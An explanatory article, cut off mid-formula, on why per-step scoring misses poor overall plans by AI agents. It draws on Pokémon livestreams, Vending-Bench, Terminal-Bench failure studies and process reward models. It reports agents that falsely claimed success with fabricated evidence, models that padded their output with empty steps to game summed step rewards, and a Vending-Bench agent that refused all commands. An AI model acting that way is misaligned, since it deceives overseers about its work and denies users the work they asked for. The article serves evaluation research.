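# Judging the strategy of AI agents when every single step looks sensible

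## What an agent run is, and how sensible steps can serve a poor plan

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools. It runs commands, opens web pages, edits files, and reads the results, and it may take hundreds of such actions in one run. A reviewer can judge how well it worked by looking at the final result or by marking each recorded action as good or bad. Neither method directly measures the overall approach, including how the agent divided the work, what resources it used, and when it gave up on something that was failing. A reviewer could approve every action in a run whose approach was wasteful, short-sighted or bound to fail.

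### The loop and its budget

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, separates the agent from the harness. It strictly defines the agent as the model and its method for choosing the next action. The harness is the software around it that executes the actions, stores information and retries what failed. In everyday use, "agent" covers both, and that looser sense is enough for judging a run, though either part can cause a poor one.

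*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a typical case. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a request, the harness runs the call, appends the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message with no tool call.

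The mix of reasoning and acting goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a model write "thoughts" between its actions. A thought only adds to the text that the model reads before it acts again, and changes nothing in the outside world. Some thoughts split a goal into parts, and others tracked progress or changed the plan. In the paper's notation, the agent has at time $t$ a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ that gives the probability of each possible next action. Researchers now take this loop of reasoning and acting so much for granted that Chen and colleagues classed only one paper in their collection as a study of the loop itself.

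A *step* is one pass through the loop and usually consists of some reasoning, one action and its result. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end, and a *trajectory* is the written record of a run.

The *budget* is what the agent may use up on the way, in steps, in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in money. Yao and colleagues capped their agent at seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because more steps did not help. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of its coding agent, recommends explicit caps such as "stop after 5 tries". A more formal version appears in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), which tracks the remaining budget as a pair, $b_t = (b_{\text{tool},t},\, b_{\text{token},t})$, and subtracts the cost of each action:

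$$b_{t+1} = b_t - C(a_t)$$

A successful tool call uses one unit of the tool budget, and the text the model writes counts against the token budget. A failed call therefore uses tokens but none of the tool budget.

This accounting leaves out the cost of reading. Each Codex query includes the whole conversation so far. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) summarises studies which found that accumulated context makes up most of the tokens and most of the cost of coding agents. Caching makes rereading cheaper but not free, so a long detour early in a run makes later steps somewhat more expensive, at least until the harness compresses the history.

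### A plan that nobody wrote down

A *plan*, or strategy, is the overall way an agent goes about a task: how it divides the work, in what order it does the parts, what resources it uses, and when it gives up an approach. Some agents write their plan down, and Codex has a built-in tool for recording and updating one. Others plan only between one action and the next, which *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) describes as implicit and local planning.

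In that case somebody has to work out the plan from the actions. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt for this. A model reads a finished trajectory and writes a first-person account of the intended approach, plus an ordered list of the tools used and the reason for each. The model must leave out what the tools returned, which seems wise, since a judge who knows the outcome will find it hard to assess the approach on its merits. A fluent summary could still credit the agent with more of a plan than it had, and the prompt's ban on invented reasoning may not fully prevent this.

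A written plan has a different weakness, because the agent may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) is about this problem. When an agent's actions differ from its plan, a judge of the run should probably go by the actions, since they used the budget and produced the result.

Lacking a written plan is not a fault in itself. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, planning everything first works well when the environment is predictable enough for the plan to stay valid, while planning along the way handles surprises better. The survey also cites an experiment on well-defined data tasks in which agents that planned the whole task first, and replanned when necessary, were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action and used two to three times fewer tokens.

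### Sensible steps

A *sensible step* is one a reviewer would accept on the evidence the agent had at that moment. Suppose an agent has to add a calendar to a website and picks a popular, well-documented library. Forty steps later it discovers the library cannot handle repeating events. The choice was sensible unless something the agent had read before choosing the library, such as a page it had opened, pointed to the problem.

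This restriction is necessary because if every step that led towards failure counted as a mistake, no failed run could consist of sensible steps, and we could not distinguish a bad plan from a bad step.

Existing labelling schemes divide steps a little differently. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled the steps of tool-using agents +1, 0 or −1. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as a request to a valid web address that happens to return an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes repeating a failed action without a real change of strategy. Sensible steps are roughly those labelled +1 or 0, but the match is imperfect because, after an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.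 A step can therefore be a fair response to everything the agent has seen and still get −1. Fan and colleagues also observe that the usefulness of a neutral step often becomes clear only from what happens later, so even careful labellers are tempted to look ahead.

### Wasteful, myopic and doomed plans

A plan is *wasteful* if it takes far more work than an available alternative. Suppose an agent has to correct a misspelt company name in 300 documents. It opens the first, fixes the name, rereads the page to be sure, and goes on to the second. Each step is sensible, but the agent could have done the job in two steps, with one search-and-replace command and a spot check. Both runs would succeed, so they would get the same pass-or-fail score.

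*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent on the same coding problem and found that the most expensive run generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the expensive runs, the agent tended to view and edit the same file repeatedly. This difference doesn't prove that the plan was poor, since repeated runs also differ by luck. But the earlier studies collected in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* found that accuracy peaks at a moderate cost, and that agents waste some of the extra tokens on work done after they already have a passing solution.

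In a *myopic* plan, the agent picks whatever looks best next and ignores what follows. For example, an agent arranging a conference trip books the cheapest flight, which is non-refundable, then finds that it lands after the last train and that the only hotel near the airport would exceed the travel allowance. Booking the cheapest flight was a reasonable choice if only flights were being compared.

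Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, describe this behaviour as a greedy policy. Let $\hat{u}(s,a)$ be a score for how good action $a$ looks in situation $s$. The greedy agent always takes the top-scoring action:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) \in \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s,a)$$

A "myopic trap" is an action that ranks highest on this score but leads to a worse outcome than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit. If $a$ scores higher than $b$ in some situation, then for any number $M$ there is a task of two or more steps in which the greedy agent earns 0 and the best policy earns at least $M$. The score doesn't depend on what comes afterwards, so one can always build a task in which $a$ leads to a dead end and $b$ leads to the reward.

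This worst-case result establishes that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. In the experiments, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by following links through a network of facts that always contained a route to the answer. When it chose greedily, it often fell into the constructed traps on its first move. Greedy choice did as well as methods that looked ahead when the experimenters forced a correct first move, and every method failed when they forced the trap. These rates can't be assumed to hold for the much stronger agents of late 2026 or for messier tasks. But forcing the first move showed fairly clearly that one early choice that looked good settled the result.

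A *doomed* plan has almost no chance of success. For example, an agent might look for a supplier's 2019 price list that the supplier never published. It searches the supplier's website, then archived copies, then trade forums, and varies its search terms sensibly. Each new search is worth a try, but thirty failures together are strong evidence that the approach will not work. Whether a plan is doomed depends on the plan, the agent and how many steps remain, since a search that cannot finish in 20 steps might finish in 200. If the task is impossible, the best plan is to find that out early and tell the user.

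Current agents seem to be bad at this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments and found them consistently over-optimistic. They kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of alerting the user. In automated code repair, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that failed attempts cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones, as the agents persisted through several unsuccessful tries. Harder bugs may explain part of that gap, since they cost more to work on and agents are more likely to fail on them.

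The categories overlap. Booking the non-refundable flight was myopic, and if there is no affordable place to stay within reach of the airport, the rest of the trip is doomed.

Avoiding such plans takes skill in dividing the task, backtracking (leaving an approach that is not working and returning to an earlier choice) and allocating resources. Chen and colleagues report that harnesses that break tasks up more aggressively are not uniformly better. Agents have failed to backtrack since the loop was introduced, when Yao and colleagues described runs in which the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. According to *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, AgentDiagnose measures both task decomposition and backtracking. Allocation has had less attention. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents use a larger budget better when they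 know about it, but left open how they should divide it. General ability does not guarantee good budgeting either, as Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how strong an agent is and how well it judges its remaining costs.

### How feedback reaches an agent

Developers can train these skills only if some score reflects them. The simplest score is an *outcome reward*, a single number based on the final result, such as whether the tests passed or the answer matched. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the only score comes after 200 steps, every step gets that score, including steps that contributed nothing.

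A *step score* is a label or number that rates one step. People can score steps by hand, but not the millions that training produces, so developers train a *process reward model* to do it. This model can provide the reward during training or help a finished agent choose among several candidate steps or attempts.

Step labels come from work on mathematical reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators grade-school problems, each with a reference solution and a model's solution. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, defined as a step that contained incorrect information or made the correct solution unreachable unless the model undid it. Every step before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which yielded 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

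Uesato and colleagues then compared two reward models. The process-supervised one learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. The outcome-supervised one also gave a score after each step, but it learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. On school arithmetic, the two kinds of supervision led to similar rates of wrong answers but differed more in the quality of the reasoning. Models trained directly on final answers reached a correct answer through at least one faulty step about 12% of the time at best, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. For agents, the two predictions can differ widely, because every step so far can be sensible while the run's chance of success is close to zero.

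In 2023 Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on harder mathematics and found that step supervision was clearly better. Chen and colleagues treat this as the field's reference result, but point out that it took 800,000 human step labels, and that nobody can collect that many for every kind of agent task.

By 2026 researchers were applying step labels to agents that use tools. The collection by Fan and colleagues has 8,509 human-labelled steps from 1,000 runs that involve web search, command lines and customer service. These runs are short, averaging between about 3 and 16 steps depending on the type of task and whether the run succeeded, while a single Codex turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. For longer runs, researchers rely more on automatic scores. SWE-TRACE, a system in the survey by Chen and colleagues, uses written rubrics to reward the steps of long software-engineering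 runs. Other methods work backwards from results because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, the correctness of a single agent action is not as clear-cut as that of a line of algebra.

According to Chen and colleagues, outcome-only signals generally become less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by producing denser signals for individual steps. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers had not yet solved the problem of dividing credit for a result among tokens, tool calls and the other parts of a long interaction.

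## How a poor plan shows itself in the record of a run

Some of the best-documented poor plans come from *Pokémon Red*, which Anthropic began livestreaming its model Claude playing in early 2025. In the game, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures for battle and collects eight badges before a final contest. The stream showed the reasoning behind each move, so viewers could see that a move made sense even when the run was making no progress.

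According to the blogger justismills, the harness gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an annotated picture of the screen and some values from the game's memory, such as the player's location. Only recent actions stayed in Claude's context, and it periodically summarized them in files it could reread and edit. A second model, the "critic", was supposed to warn Claude when it went off course.

### Losing on purpose at Mt. Moon

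Mt. Moon is a small but confusing cave on the way from the first badge to Cerulean City. If all the player's creatures faint, the game sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center (a healing station) they visited. This happened to Claude partway through the cave, and it concluded for no good reason that it was now on the far side. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals and, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, deleted its notes on the cave.

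Claude's next steps followed logically from its belief that it was past the cave. When it found itself inside again, it concluded that it had gone backwards and had to get out. It couldn't find a direct exit, but losing a battle would take it straight back to the Pokémon Center, so it let its whole team faint. It then searched outside for a road to Cerulean City that didn't exist, wandered back into the cave and lost on purpose again. It did this at least eight times in a row. It also wrote a strategy document for losing this way, which it used at the expense of all its other notes. The critic assured Claude that it had beaten Mt. Moon.

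These moves were competent given the false note. The penalty for losing is small in this game, and losing reliably took Claude where it wanted to go. The strategy was bad because it depended on a claim that Claude had never tested. Claude counted waking up at the Pokémon Center as success, but this couldn't test the claim, because Claude would have woken up there whichever side of the cave the building was on. Claude's failure to find the road was evidence against the claim, but Claude responded by looking for the road again.

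The critic may have failed because it relied on the same notes. People can misjudge such a plan too. Engadget lists the deliberate fainting among the "more novel solutions" that showed Claude getting better at planning, before mentioning the false belief. Claude got through the cave after a little under three days. Some viewers reported that the critic had noticed the loop by then.

### Searching everywhere but the right place

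Other long delays were mostly failed searches. One promising run ended near Cerulean City because Claude did not realise it had to talk to a character called Bill before the story could continue. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, spent about four days circling a gym whose entrance was behind a small tree. Claude knew the game's "cut" move was somehow involved, so it tried to cut through the roof. It left to do another part of the game, and when it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

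*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a much longer search. In an office building called Silph Co., Opus 4.5 needed a key card that lay on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. The model treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook them for characters. It searched the building's floors repeatedly for weeks, ignoring the card the few times it noticed it. The search took just over 50,000 reasoning steps, compared with 29,000 for the entire run before it. Then, on one trip, the model picked up the card for no apparent reason.

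Going floor by floor is a sound way to search a large building. The fault was in a rule about what to ignore, and more searching could not make up for it. A reviewer looking at one step would see a reasonable decision to try another floor. They would have to read a longer stretch of the record to see that Claude kept repeating the search and never revisited the rule.

The next model, Opus 4.6, reached the game's last cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. To get through, the player has to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but each later puzzle had more possible positions, so this method became hopeless. Bradshaw says the model struggled because it could not see the switches. One commenter on the post disagrees, recalling that the model often noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it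 as decoration. If so, better vision alone would not have fixed the plan.

Giving up sooner doesn't always help. Another commenter observed that Opus 4.7 changed tactics more readily, which helped within a puzzle. But it also left caves it could have solved and lost time travelling between unfinished tasks. Earlier Claudes sometimes had a move called Dig, which let them leave a cave when they got confused but reset its puzzles, so they had to redo finished work.

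### Newer models and their harnesses

Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the sister game *Pokémon Blue* a year earlier with a stronger harness, and Gemini models have since done it with progressively weaker ones. For Opus 4.7, the developer of Claude's harness added tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, and let the model queue more button presses per step. By then the harness no longer included a critic. These harness differences make step counts from different models hard to compare, though Bradshaw credits Opus 4.7's win mainly to better vision and many small improvements in the model.

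Fable 5 made the next advance with less support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from June 2026, reports that the model beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. The blogger qingze built a similar harness of about 800 lines, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Fable 5 took 1,785 turns to win the first badge with it, and the run to that point cost $65.40.

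qingze then read the model's reasoning and found that some of the plan came from memory. The instructions had told Fable 5 not to rely on what it knew about Pokémon games. Even so, 141 turns before the game gave it a parcel to deliver, it had written down which town to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. A good plan in a famous game is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan in an unfamiliar one.

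*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a working route to the first gym in *Pokémon* and another in *Tuxemon*, an obscure open-source game of the same type, and asked them to make each route faster. The models' rankings on the two games correlated at −0.18, so doing well on one did not predict doing well on the other. However, the gains on *Pokémon* were all tiny, which makes that ranking noisy.

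Help with strategy can also come from another model. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports on Jev, which is not a language model and picked its moves from a list of choices. Jev finished the game in under a week, but Claude Opus 5 coached it through its dead ends. To credit a strategy to one model, a judge has to know who or what else contributed to it.

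### A slow plan that works

By October 2026 the strongest models could reach the first badge, so the difference between them was how long they took. Fujinuma and colleagues measured this in frames, the images the game displays at roughly 60 per second. Opus 5 took about 160,000 frames, compared with about 283,000 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 477,000 for Grok 4.6. The human world record is about 40,435, or some 11 minutes of play. That is a harsh standard, since most competent players are nowhere near it, but the gap between the models is also large.

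A second experiment shows more clearly how an agent can persist with a wasteful plan. The agent received a complete list of button presses that finished a level, edited it, and learned whether the new version reached the goal and in how many frames. It could do this 200 times. On a level of the platform game *SuperTux*, the starting route took 9,498 frames. All seven models stayed within about 12% of it. When they had to find a route of their own, five of the six models tested finished 3.8 to 4.9 times faster than they had with the slow route as a starting point:

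| Model | Frames, own route | Frames, starting from the slow route |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 |

The sixth model, GLM 5.2, reached the goal only when it had the slow route as an example, so a working example is not always a handicap, though it was a serious one for the others. Each of their small edits was reasonable, because it kept a route that worked and might save a few frames, but they should have discarded that route instead of refining it.

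When Fujinuma and colleagues let the agents test up to 200 candidates per turn, all the models they tried on this level escaped the slow route, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got down to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record. With only one test per turn, agents may have stayed on the slow route because a bold change usually breaks a working route at first, and one failed test uses up the turn. In the record, this kind of waste looks like steady progress, with a long series of small gains and no attempt at a different route.

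### Stuck runs in business and programming

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each task was simple, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. Results varied widely between runs. According to The Decoder, every model had runs that went badly wrong after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got into a "meltdown" loop, and the models rarely recovered.

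In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly decided that a supplier had defrauded it and sent a series of increasingly wild threats. Another agent ended up refusing all commands and declared that the business was dead and now a matter for law enforcement. The final messages are absurd, but the early ones may have seemed reasonable, since a customer who really has been cheated should complain, and then complain more firmly. As at Mt. Moon, the agent misread the situation and escalated its response when it should have checked the facts. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well not break down so dramatically.

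*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case from programming, in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the tool Git tracks. At step 2, GPT-5 ran a command to move into that folder, but the command failed without printing anything. It normally prints nothing when it works, so GPT-5 proceeded as if it had succeeded. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, and the first clear error came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not in a repository. The pages themselves may have been good. A single command to display the current folder, run before the 16 steps of writing, would have exposed the problem.

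Another run began with a less excusable mistake, when Gemini 2.5 Pro misread an error message. It had to create a shared folder and used `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights. The command failed with an error that `sudo` could not be found, which meant only that the program was missing. Gemini took the error to mean that it lacked permission to create the folder. It then built the folder in the wrong place, its own home directory. Most of its work there was competent, including setting the right owner and access rules and checking them carefully.

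### What agents do after a run is lost

These two runs come from a collection by Zhao and colleagues, who combined seven models, mostly from 2025, with three harnesses and ran them on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They kept the 89 tasks with complete results, which gave 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run. Two people then independently reviewed the full record and settled the final labels, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.78 and 0.94).

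For each failed run the annotators marked three points:

- $t_{\text{err}}$, the decisive error, meaning the one that in hindsight determined the failure
- $t_{\text{lock}}$, the point after which the agent never corrected course
- $t_{\text{obs}}$, the first visible sign that something was wrong

The medians were about step 7, step 12 and step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. So half of these runs had gone wrong by about step 7, usually well before the output showed it. Measured run by run, the median gap between error and lock-in was a single step, shorter than those figures suggest, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

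"Lock-in" here means only that the agent did not recover. Recovery may still have been possible, and one could test this by restarting the agent from that point many times. In the website example, GPT-5 could presumably have copied its pages into the right folder even at step 23.

The annotators also recorded what each agent mostly did after lock-in. "Wasted steps" in the table are all the steps taken after that point.

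| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The first two rows cover 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the wasted steps. Of the two, repairing the wrong problem wastes more steps and is probably harder to spot. The agent has detected that something is wrong and tries one plausible fix after another. A reviewer who checks each fix individually will miss the mistake, because it is in the diagnosis that all the fixes share.

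Fabrication was more common than its row shows, because it also appeared alongside other behaviours. In all, 26% of failed runs contained a false claim of success backed by fake evidence. In 84% of those runs, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it looks more like a response to failure than a cause of it. When an agent confidently reports success after a long struggle, the report is worth checking independently.

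Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error, so making an error did not by itself distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. The difference is partly because a successful recovery stops when it works, while a failed one can continue until the run ends, so the 5-step median should not be read as a deadline.

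The agent's reaction to warnings may be more informative. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such signals, the agent responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This comparison is not entirely fair either, because the agent often had little time to respond before lock-in in the failed runs. It does fit the annotators' findings, which attributed 58% of decisive errors to misuse of information the agent had and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill.

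The harness, the software around the model, also affected these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks with one harness and 40% with another. A judge should therefore be careful about blaming a failure on the model's strategy before seeing how the model does with a different harness.

### Loops that simple detectors catch, and loops they miss

People often use "stuck in a loop" to describe two different problems. In a mechanical loop, the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result. The cause may be the model or the harness, for instance if the harness retries a failed call without a stopping condition. In a strategic loop, the agent varies its actions but keeps trying the same underlying idea.

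Mechanical loops are fairly easy to detect. A program can compare each call and its result with the previous ten or twenty and raise an alarm after, say, three exact matches. It should ignore details such as timestamps, which can differ when the results are otherwise identical. It should also allow for legitimate waiting, such as when an agent checks every minute whether a long job has finished. Another simple check is whether anything in the environment has changed over the last few steps.

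Neither check would have caught the plan at Mt. Moon. Claude fought different battles, pressed different buttons and moved between the cave and the Pokémon Center, so the calls differed and the screen kept changing. The checks would also miss a programming agent that edits a new file with each mistaken repair. A cap on steps would eventually stop both runs, but it would also stop a slow run that was about to succeed.

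Comparing the agent's reasoning over time is a better way to detect a poor plan. At Mt. Moon, Claude justified each defeat in much the same way, and software that measures text similarity might have detected this. But this check would miss an agent that thinks of a new explanation for every failed repair, and it would wrongly flag one that correctly applies the same procedure to 300 documents.

Counting the steps since the last real progress is more promising for strategic loops. Fujinuma and colleagues track 13 milestones on the way to the first badge in *Pokémon*, and a stuck run appears as a flat line when these are charted. The milestones have to come from the environment because an agent's own list can mislead, as Claude's did when it recorded Mt. Moon as cleared. Most tasks outside games have no ready-made list, so somebody has to write one. A flat line also shows only that the agent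 is not advancing, and the agent could be working through a hard part of a good plan.

An alarm also leaves the cause in place. In an early test by qingze, a small model wrote in its notes that all movement directions failed, and followed that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. Restarting such an agent with the same notes would probably have the same result. qingze instead changed the instructions, which now tell the model to treat its notes as past guesses and test any claim that it is stuck.

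### Signs to look for

These signs indicate which part of a long record to read closely. None of them proves that a plan is poor, since difficult tasks can also produce most of them.

- The plan depends on a claim that the agent never checked. Find where the claim first appears and see what the agent had actually observed by then.
- The agent counts something as success that would have happened even if its belief were false.
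- Several different repairs have failed, and all of them assume the same cause.
- A search has covered the same ground more than once, while an early decision about what to ignore still stands.
- A method that worked on a small case is getting much more expensive with each new one.
- The agent keeps improving the first approach that worked and has never tried another.
- An error message or unexpected result appears, and the next few steps do not respond to it.
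- The agent has retreated several times, and each retreat destroyed finished work.
- Many steps have passed since the last milestone that someone could confirm without the agent's notes.
- After a long series of failures the agent suddenly reports success, and the only evidence is its own.

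## Why scoring each step misses a poor plan

Most signs of a poor plan appear only when a reviewer compares steps that are far apart in the record. A step score rates one step at a time. It may measure whether the step is correct, whether it makes visible progress, or how it affects the chance of success, and what it misses depends on which of these it measures. Researchers call all three kinds "process reward models", so it helps to compare them on one small example with exact numbers.

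### A bug in one of twelve modules

Suppose an agent has 30 steps to fix a bug in a program with 12 modules. The bug is equally likely to be in any of them.

Under plan A, the agent reads the modules one by one. Reading a module takes 4 steps and always shows whether the bug is there, and the fix takes 5 more. If the bug is in the $k$-th module it reads, the run needs $4k + 5$ steps. The run fits the step budget only if $k \le 6$, so plan A succeeds with probability 6/12.

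Under plan B, the agent first takes 6 steps to write a test script that can check half of the remaining modules at once. Each round of testing takes 3 steps, and successive rounds cut the candidates from 12 to 6, 3, at most 2, and finally 1. With at most four rounds and 5 steps for the fix, the run needs at most $6 + 4 \times 3 + 5 = 23$ steps, so plan B always succeeds.

Every step of both plans is sensible. Reading code is a normal way to look for a bug, and so is writing a test.

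### Scores for correctness

In AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, annotators give a tool-using agent's step +1 if it advances the task, which includes using a tool properly, reducing uncertainty or correcting an earlier error. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.767), so people can apply the criteria fairly consistently.

The annotators did not have to say whether another approach would have used less of the budget, or whether the budget would last. The scheme comes closest to judging strategy when it gives −1 for repeating a failed approach. In their analysis of labelling errors, Fan and colleagues also separate acceptable exploration (0) from redundant attempts (−1) and from exhaustive search that the task requires (+1). Plan A is an exhaustive search. To decide whether the task requires it, an annotator would have to think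 of plan B, which does not appear in the record of a plan A run.

Fan and colleagues narrowed the question further by instructing AI judges to use only the information available at each point, and to give +1 to a step that carries out a specific user request even if it departs from the overall goal. These rules are reasonable for finding faulty steps, but they give a judge little reason to consider the plan.

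In the example, each module the agent reads and rules out reduces uncertainty, so all of plan A's steps get +1. Plan B's steps also all get +1 if the annotator can see the point of the test script. A more cautious annotator might give the six script-writing steps 0, because their use only becomes clear later. Plan B would then average 17/23, or about 0.74, in a 23-step run, while a plan A run that fails would average 1.

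Suppose every step does get 1. The step scores can then be combined in several ways:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average step score | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest step score | 1 | 1 |
| Product of step scores | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of step scores, mean over runs | 24.5 | 22 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the sum distinguishes the plans, and it favours the wrong one. Plan A's failed runs use all 30 steps and get the highest total, while its luckiest run takes 9 steps and gets the lowest. Plan B takes 20 or 23 steps, so its totals fall in between.

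*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives the product of the step scores as the usual score for a partial solution. If the scorer is slightly unsure, the product has the opposite bias, because it penalises longer runs. If each correct step scores 0.98, the product is about 0.83 for plan A's 9-step run, 0.63 for a 23-step run of plan B and 0.55 for a 30-step failure. The 9-step run therefore ranks first, even though it is a lucky run of the poor plan.

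Training a model on the sum of its step scores can make it less accurate. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a standard test started at 24.9%. Rewarding only correct final answers raised it to 30.6%, but adding summed step scores to that reward lowered it to 11.2%. In one solution, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, followed by single words and an emoji. These empty steps each scored between 0.12 and 0.20, so every one raised the total, which reached 146.

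*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that, when trained on summed step scores, learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem. It proposes crediting each step with the lowest score among that step and all later ones, so that padding no longer helps. This fixes the bias towards length, but it cannot separate plans A and B, whose lowest scores are equal. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), some studies found models that instead exploited the reward model by writing extremely few steps, without becoming more accurate.

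Step scores can also leave the parts of a solution inconsistent with each other. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters often contradicted itself after training on step rewards alone. Its solutions scored 0.22 on a measure of validity, compared with 0.60 when the outcome made up a tenth of the reward. Models this small may be unusually prone to this problem, so the effects are probably not the same size in current agents.

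Correctness labels are still useful for choosing between finished runs. When Fan and colleagues picked one of eight attempts at each research question in a set, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking reached 56.6% by judging outcomes alone and 64.2% when step labels refined the choice.

### Scores for visible progress

A progress score measures how much of the task the agent has visibly done. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) mentions one such system, Web-Shepherd, which gives web agents feedback on each step from a checklist of sub-goals. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a subtler measure for mathematics. After each step $k$ it computes $\ell_k$, the model's log-probability of the correct answer, and rewards only an improvement on the best value so far. In symbols, this amounts to

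$$r_k = \max\left(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

A step that adds no new information gets zero, which stops padding from earning anything.

In the bug example, the natural measure of progress is the number of modules ruled out. If the bug has not turned up after 8 steps, plan A has ruled out two modules and plan B none. At step 9, plan B's first test rules out six at once. A progress score therefore favours plan B over a whole run. But it gives plan B no credit for its first 6 steps, so an agent that chooses each step by its immediate progress will never write the script.

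Considering several options at once does not necessarily help. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial attempts, extends each of them and drops those with the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues proved that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad, and they extend the result to beam search. For any number of attempts kept, there is a task in which the search drops the best path after the first decision and ends with nothing. They also prove that looking one step ahead is enough in some tasks where every agent guided only by step scores earns nothing. But in the bug example, the agent would have to look nine steps ahead.

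### How a progress bonus can pay for going in circles

Suppose a developer adds a bonus of +1 each time the agent rules out a module. The agent could rule out module 1, edit it so that it needs checking again, and rule it out again. Each repetition earns another +1 because the agent is rewarded for progress but not penalized for losing it. In a case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely.

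*Potential-based reward shaping* prevents this. The developer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, such as the number of modules ruled out. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the bonus is simply the change in potential, so the agent loses a point when a module needs checking again. Over a run of $T$ steps the bonuses add up to

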